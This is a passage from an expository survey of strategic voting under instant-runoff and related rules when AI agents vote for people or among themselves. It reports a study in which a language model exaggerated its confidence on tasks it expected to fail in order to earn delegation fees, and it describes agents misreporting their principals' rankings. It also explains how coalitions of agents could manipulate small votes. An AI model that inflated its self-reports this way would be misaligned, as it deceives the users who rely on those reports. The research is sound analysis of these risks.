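where value means the principal's expected utility, given what they believe about the other ballots. Honest instructions are optimal exactly when this difference is zero, which means the agent already casts the best ballot the principal could have steered it to. Dube calls such an agent loyal.

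The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and Dube doesn't present it as a deep result. It is useful because it separates how well an agent performs from whether its principal has a reason to lie to it. The five-voter election shows the difference. The principal's true ranking is A, B, C, and the other four ballots are the same as before.

| Agent | Principal's instructions | Ballot cast | Winner |
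|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the ranking it receives | A, B, C (true) | A, B, C | C |
| Copies the ranking it receives | B, A, C (false) | B, A, C | B |
| Searches for the best ballot | A, B, C (true) | B, A, C | B |
| Casts the same ballot whatever it hears | Any | A, B, C | C |

With the copying agent, the principal has to lie to avoid electing C, just as they would if they filled in the ballot themselves. With the searching agent, they can tell the truth and the agent will lie for them. The organisers receive the ballot B, A, C in both cases, so they can't tell from it whether the principal or the agent misreported. The agent that always casts the same ballot is useless, but it also gives its principal no reason to lie.

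A principal who lies to a searching agent can end up with a worse winner. In the 22-voter election described earlier, a searching agent that knew the last voter's true ranking (A, B, C, D) would put D first and A second, which elects A. Suppose instead that the principal expects to need a compromise and tells the agent that B is their favourite. The agent would then rank D first and B second, which elects B, the principal's second choice. A principal therefore needs to know whether their agent votes strategically before deciding what to tell it.

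As a safeguard, a voting platform could require agents to submit their principals' rankings unchanged, which would turn every searching agent into a copying one. But principals who understood the rule could still elect B by giving their agents a false ranking. The requirement would stop agents from misreporting but give principals a reason to do it themselves, although a principal without software might not know which false ranking to give.

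Dube proves a general version of this conflict for cases where one reachable action is better than all the others. If a restriction stops honest instructions from producing that action but some other instructions still can, the principal has a reason to lie. To remove that reason, the restriction must either leave the best action available to honest principals or make it unavailable to everyone. For IRV, the second option would mean forbidding some rankings, even for people who sincerely hold them.

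The theorem applies to any procedure, including a vote, but Dube tested it only in auctions. In July 2026, 25 models from five companies each bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The best bid was half of what the item was worth to the client. After each model had chosen its bid, Dube shrank any bid above 40 without telling the model. A client who valued the item at 200 should have had a bid of 100 but got one of 64. To get a bid of 100, the client would have had to claim a value of 380.

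With all 25 models, clients could gain by exaggerating, on average by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. In a second test, five of the models chose from a list of permitted bids that included the best one. Four picked it, so their clients had no reason to exaggerate, but GPT-4o bid too high. A strict ceiling of 40 on every bid also removed the incentive to exaggerate, but left clients worse off because no instructions could produce the best bid.

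Because Dube added these limits from outside, the tests confirm how the theorem works with real models but don't measure how loyal the models are. They also show that most current models, when told to maximise a client's gain in a simple auction, can work out the best action without help. An honest principal benefits from that ability only if nothing else changes the agent's choice.

### Agents that serve their principals badly

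An agent can also misreport its principal's preferences by mistake. In *LLM Voting*, giving models a persona brought their votes closer to people's on some topics but made the models more self-interested than people were. The order of the options also affected the votes. If an agent ranks a candidate higher because the name was listed first, the organisers receive a false ranking that nobody intended.

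Training can reduce this problem. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to stand in for particular people in a group seeking consensus, and found the approach feasible. *Generative AI voting* (2026) studies assistants that vote for people who would otherwise abstain, and concludes that fair methods of collective choice can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies. These good average results are reassuring about the outcome of a vote, but less reassuring for a person whose agent misrepresented them.

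An agent may also have interests that conflict with its principal's. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports how confident it is, and the user decides whether to delegate. A user who delegates sees whether the agent succeeded, so exaggeration can damage the agent's reputation. The paper proves that always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of the game. If users believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

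The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, this behaviour eliminated 68% of what users could have gained from delegating. Even a user who knew how the agent exaggerated could not have avoided most of that loss, because the agent's reports no longer contained enough information to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

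A company that charges for each vote its agents cast would create a similar incentive. Its agents could overstate how well they understood a principal's preferences to be allowed to vote, and the principal would be even less likely to catch them. A failed task is usually visible, but a principal who sees only the winner can't tell whether the agent ranked the candidates as the principal would have wanted.

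## Votes in which every participant is an AI agent

AI agents already vote among themselves, usually to choose one answer when several have worked on the same question, but they rarely use IRV. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Most let a single agent decide or took a plurality vote, and every system that voted used plurality or a variant of it, such as requiring a majority. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) similarly found that when agents debate a problem, a majority vote, a judge or a consensus usually settles the answer.

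Majority voting is still the standard method, according to *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Their system puts each question to up to nine models, starting with those that most often agreed with the final answer to similar questions, and stops when the remaining votes can't change the leader. It used an average of 5.84 models per question and was as accurate as polling all nine.

*Lark* (2025) uses the name "ranked-choice voting" for a weighted Borda count, not IRV. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for agent debates whose "ranked voting" option adds up each answer's ranks, which is also a Borda count. IRV's hardness proofs don't apply to either system, and the simple recipe from 1989 is enough to manipulate both. Borda was among the most vulnerable rules in Green-Armytage's simulations, although *Lark* calls its count robust to strategic manipulation.

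Real IRV counts appear mainly in experiments. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had a model rank the possible answers to each question eight times and counted the rankings by IRV. With a small Llama model, average accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 62.5% for a majority vote on single answers. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) is closer to a political vote. In its simulated referendum, 77 GPT-4o agents representing Chicago residents each ranked five transport policies.

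One ballot can easily change the result in votes this small. Wang and colleagues explain IRV with eight rankings: three of a, b, c; two of b, c, a; and three of c, a, b. Answer b drops out and c beats a by five to three. If one of the responses that rank a first had put b first instead, a would have dropped out and b would have beaten c by five to three. The model had no reason to make this change, because its task was only to answer correctly.

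Agents have a reason to misreport when they represent people who want different things, for example in a vote on how to spend a shared budget. When a question has a correct answer, another method may work better than a vote. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the answer a judge model ranked first was right 69.0% of the time, 5.2 percentage points more often than the majority's answer.

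### Three agents out of 21

Suppose 21 agents use IRV to choose among six options, and every ballot ranks all six. An agent that knows the other 20 ballots can test all 720 possible rankings in less than a thousandth of a second at a million counts a second. Three agents that coordinate, and that know the other 18 ballots and the rule for breaking ties, have 62,467,440 combinations of ballots to test if it doesn't matter which agent casts which. Counting them all takes about a minute at the same speed, or 52 minutes for a slow program that does 20,000 counts a second.

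Trying every combination soon becomes impractical for larger coalitions, but it is unnecessary. At any point in an IRV count, all that matters is which options remain and which of them each coalition ballot currently supports. A search can start with every way of spreading the coalition's ballots over the six options and drop the last-placed option each time. Whenever a coalition ballot loses its option, the search tries each remaining option as that ballot's next choice. The last column shows the most positions this search can need:

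| Coordinated agents | Combinations of ballots | Time to count them all | Positions to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62,467,440 | 1 minute | 832 |
| 4 | 11.3 billion | 3.1 hours | 1,452 |
| 5 | 1.6 trillion | 19 days | 2,364 |
| 6 | 198 trillion | 6.3 years | 3,653 |

Computational hardness therefore does not protect a vote of this size. Kaesberg (2024) remarks in passing in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* that rules designed to be hard to manipulate "are not useful in a small scope".

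Trying every combination of ballots would be infeasible in a city election. The smallest scheme in San Francisco's District 7 needed 798 voters, and with seven candidates the number of ways to combine 798 complete rankings has more than a thousand digits. Better methods avoid that enumeration in city elections too, so the more important differences between a city election and a vote among agents are in voting power and information. Three agents make up a seventh of an electorate of 21, while a seventh of the District 7 voters would be about 5,600 people. District 7 voters also cast secret ballots.

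### Visible ballots and repeated rounds

Agents' votes pass through software that may record them. The toolkit that Becker and colleagues describe gives researchers a log of every message and vote. In one setting, every agent sees all the others' messages, and a tie leads to another round of debate and voting. A log helps a manipulator only if the agents can read it before they vote. If they vote in turn and can see earlier ballots, the last agent to vote knows all the other ballots.

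Suppose the 21 agents have the following true preferences. No agent ranks D, E or F first, so these options drop out immediately and the table omits them. When options tie for last place, the one later in the alphabet drops out.

| Agents | True ranking of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 9 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, A, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, B, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

If everyone votes honestly, A has nine first choices, and B and C have six each. C loses the tie-break and drops out, and B beats A by 11 to 10. An A supporter who can see the other ballots would put C first. B would then come last with six and drop out, and A would beat C by 11 to 10.

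If the vote is repeated, an agent can learn to manipulate it without seeing any ballots. Of the 720 rankings an A supporter could submit, all 240 that put C above both A and B elect A. If the other agents keep voting honestly, an A supporter that tries rankings at random and sees only the winner will find one that elects A after about three rounds on average.

Kaesberg found that changing what agents knew when they voted made little difference to their accuracy. But those agents were all trying to find a correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about agents with conflicting goals.

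### Options that agents write themselves

Agents can propose options as well as rank them. If each of 21 agents proposes a plan, the plans will average one first choice each, so there may be no plan far enough behind for candidate removal to delete. A single agent can still find its best ballot quickly, because the one-voter search examines at most 46,366 positions for 21 options.

Some of the difficulty returns when agents form a coalition. With 21 options, three agents could have to search up to 590 million positions, which takes about ten minutes at a million a second. With 40 options, the maximum is 1.8 quadrillion positions, which would take about 57 years at the same speed. Even so, a coalition that would settle for any improvement on the honest result could test a few million combinations and use the best. If an organiser shortlisted six of the 40 plans to make the vote manageable,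 manipulation would become easy again.

Agents can also submit several versions of one plan. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that near-duplicates are easy to add when the options are drafts of a text. Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. IRV is independent of clones, which means that adding or removing one never changes whether a member of the clone group wins, or which option wins otherwise.

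Berker and colleagues illustrate this with twelve voters and two versions of A:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

Under plurality, the two versions split their support and B wins with four votes. Without A2 on the ballot, A1 would have won with five. Under IRV, A2 drops out first, its ballots go to A1, and A1 beats B in the last round by eight to four.

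However, independence of clones doesn't protect the choice between the two versions. Nine of the twelve voters prefer A2 to A1, and A2 would have won if it had been the only version. An agent that prefers A1 could therefore change the winner by proposing it alongside A2. Berker and colleagues show how to fix this by voting first among groups of clones and then within the winning group, which elects A2 here. But a single agent could undo the grouping by ranking B between A1 and A2, so that the two would no longer be clones.

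IRV's guarantee also fails for options that are only nearly clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, gives a family of examples, one of which happens to have 21 voters:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |
| 5 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

Of the 21 voters, 17 rank A and B next to each other. D drops out first with four votes, and A goes on to win. Without B, the last two ballots would count for D, which would then have six votes to C's five. C would drop out instead, and D would beat A by 11 to 10. An agent that wants A can therefore make it win by also proposing a near-copy of it. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, this can happen no matter how small the share of voters who rank another option between the two versions.

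Delemazure also studied 2,581 votes in which five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In 36.5% of the votes, at least two statements were exact clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. For pairs that only one of the five people ranked apart, removing either statement left the result essentially unchanged in 85% of cases under IRV, 73% under plurality and 71% under Borda. IRV handles near-copies better than those rules, but agents may still be able to manipulate the result if they can see the rankings before they propose options.

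### When every agent searches

So far, the agents outside the coalition have voted honestly. If they all search for their best ballot, each has to predict how the others will vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* can't show what happens then, because it tests one model against four fixed ballots.

In the example with nine A supporters, each can see that putting C first would elect A if the others voted honestly. The result depends on how many of them do it:

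| A supporters who put C first, then A, then B | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | B |
| 1 | A |
| 2 or 3 | C |
| 4 | B |
| 5 to 9 | C |

If all nine agents put C first, they elect C, which they like less than A or B. If each instead puts C first with probability 1/9, A wins 39% of the time, B 36% and C 25%. Unlike copies working for one principal, agents with different principals would have to agree on who casts the false ballot.

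Other agents can also respond. Suppose one A supporter has put C first and A is about to win. One of the five agents that rank C, B, A can prevent this by putting B first. C then drops out with six votes, and B beats A by 11 to 10. B would also have won if every agent had voted honestly, but now two ballots are false. This is an equilibrium because no agent can get a result it prefers by changing only its own ballot.

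An equilibrium can also elect the candidate every agent likes least. If all 21 agents put F first on their ballots, for example, no single agent can change the result. Researchers therefore ask which equilibria voters would reach if they started from honest ballots and took turns switching to their best response. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) notes that under plurality this process always reaches an equilibrium.

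Iterative voting under STV may never settle. Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues prove this with a four-voter example in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*. Agent 1's true ranking is D, B, A, C and agent 2's is A, C, B, D. Agent 3 always submits C, D, B, A and agent 4 always submits D, A, B, C. In a tie, the option later in the alphabet drops out.

| Step | Agent 1 submits | Agent 2 submits | Winner |
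|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, B, A, C | A, C, B, D | D |
| 2 | D, B, A, C | C, A, B, D | C |
| 3 | B, D, A, C | C, A, B, D | B |
| 4 | B, D, A, C | A, C, B, D | A |

Agent 1 then goes back to its honest ballot, D wins again, and the cycle repeats. Each time an agent changes its ballot, it prefers the new winner to the previous one.

Such cycles seem to be rare. Koolyk and colleagues ran millions of simulations of STV and five other rules, with ten voters and four candidates. They confirmed no cycles, but fewer than 6,000 runs had still not settled when they were stopped after 10,000 steps, and it is unknown whether those would have. Most combinations of voting rule and strategy settled within ten steps on average.

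When voters did change their ballots under STV, the winner under honest voting still won at most 45% of the time. The new winners tended to do better on a Borda count of the honest rankings, so strategic voting often helped the group. But in these simulations only one voter changed their ballot at a time, and each knew all the current ballots. Agents that all respond at once can overshoot, as the nine A supporters would.

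A misreport can also become less attractive when other voters are strategic. Eggers and Nowacki report on the Journal of Politics blog that opportunities to gain from misreporting under IRV tended to disappear as other voters became more strategic. Their data come from large election surveys, so the pattern may not hold for a committee of 21 agents.

### Sealed ballots and random choice

Organisers can remove much of the information that manipulators need by collecting sealed ballots in a single round. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) notes that under most forms of repeated voting, agents need to know everyone's votes to work out their best response. With sealed ballots they have to guess those votes, and in a single round they can't test and correct their guesses. Organisers should also avoid a practice vote, since the small neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained could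 exploit IRV knowing only who would win an honest vote.

If the agents don't trust anyone to hold the ballots, each can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its ballot, which hides the ranking but would expose any later change. The agents reveal their ballots once all the fingerprints are published. But abstaining can sometimes help a voter under IRV, so the last agent to reveal could see the other ballots, work out that its own would elect a worse option, and withhold it. The organisers would need to penalise withholding or have a way to open ballots without the agent's help.

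Sealing ballots has little downside if the agents have already discussed the question. Kaesberg found that having agents draft their solutions independently improved decisions, so some secrecy may help. However, the discussion and earlier ballots on similar questions can reveal how agents will vote. Copies of one model may also be able to predict each other's votes without any record. Sealed ballots make manipulation less reliable, but an agent can still choose its ranking by simulating the other agents' likely ballots.

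Randomness can remove the incentive to misreport. Under random ballot, the organiser draws one ballot and elects its first choice. An agent's ranking matters only if the organiser draws it, and then an honest first choice gives the agent its favourite. This holds however much computing power the agents have, even if they form coalitions and every other ballot is public. The draw must use a source of randomness that no participant can control, and nobody may repeat it because they dislike the result.

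Merely breaking ties at random doesn't have this effect. In the example with nine A supporters, a coin toss between B and C would give A a 50% chance of winning under honest voting. But one A supporter could make A's victory certain by ranking C first, which would remove the tie.

However, the result of a random ballot often goes against what most voters want. In the same example, B would beat either A or C head to head, but random ballot elects B only 29% of the time. It elects C just as often, although 12 of the 21 agents prefer both A and B to C. A plan that one agent ranks first and the other 20 rank last still has a one in 21 chance of winning. Each ballot an actor adds also raises the chance that its choice wins, so organisers would still need to check identities.

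The drawback of random ballot is much smaller when agents mostly agree. Zhao and colleagues compared it with IRV on three sets of multiple-choice questions, testing eight models with ten agents built on the same model in each vote. IRV was more accurate in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but in 15 of them the difference was less than one percentage point. The largest gap was for GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge, where IRV chose the right answer 81.9% of the time and random ballot 75.6%. Agents that represent people with different interests would agree less often, so a single ballot would be a poorer guide to what the group wants.
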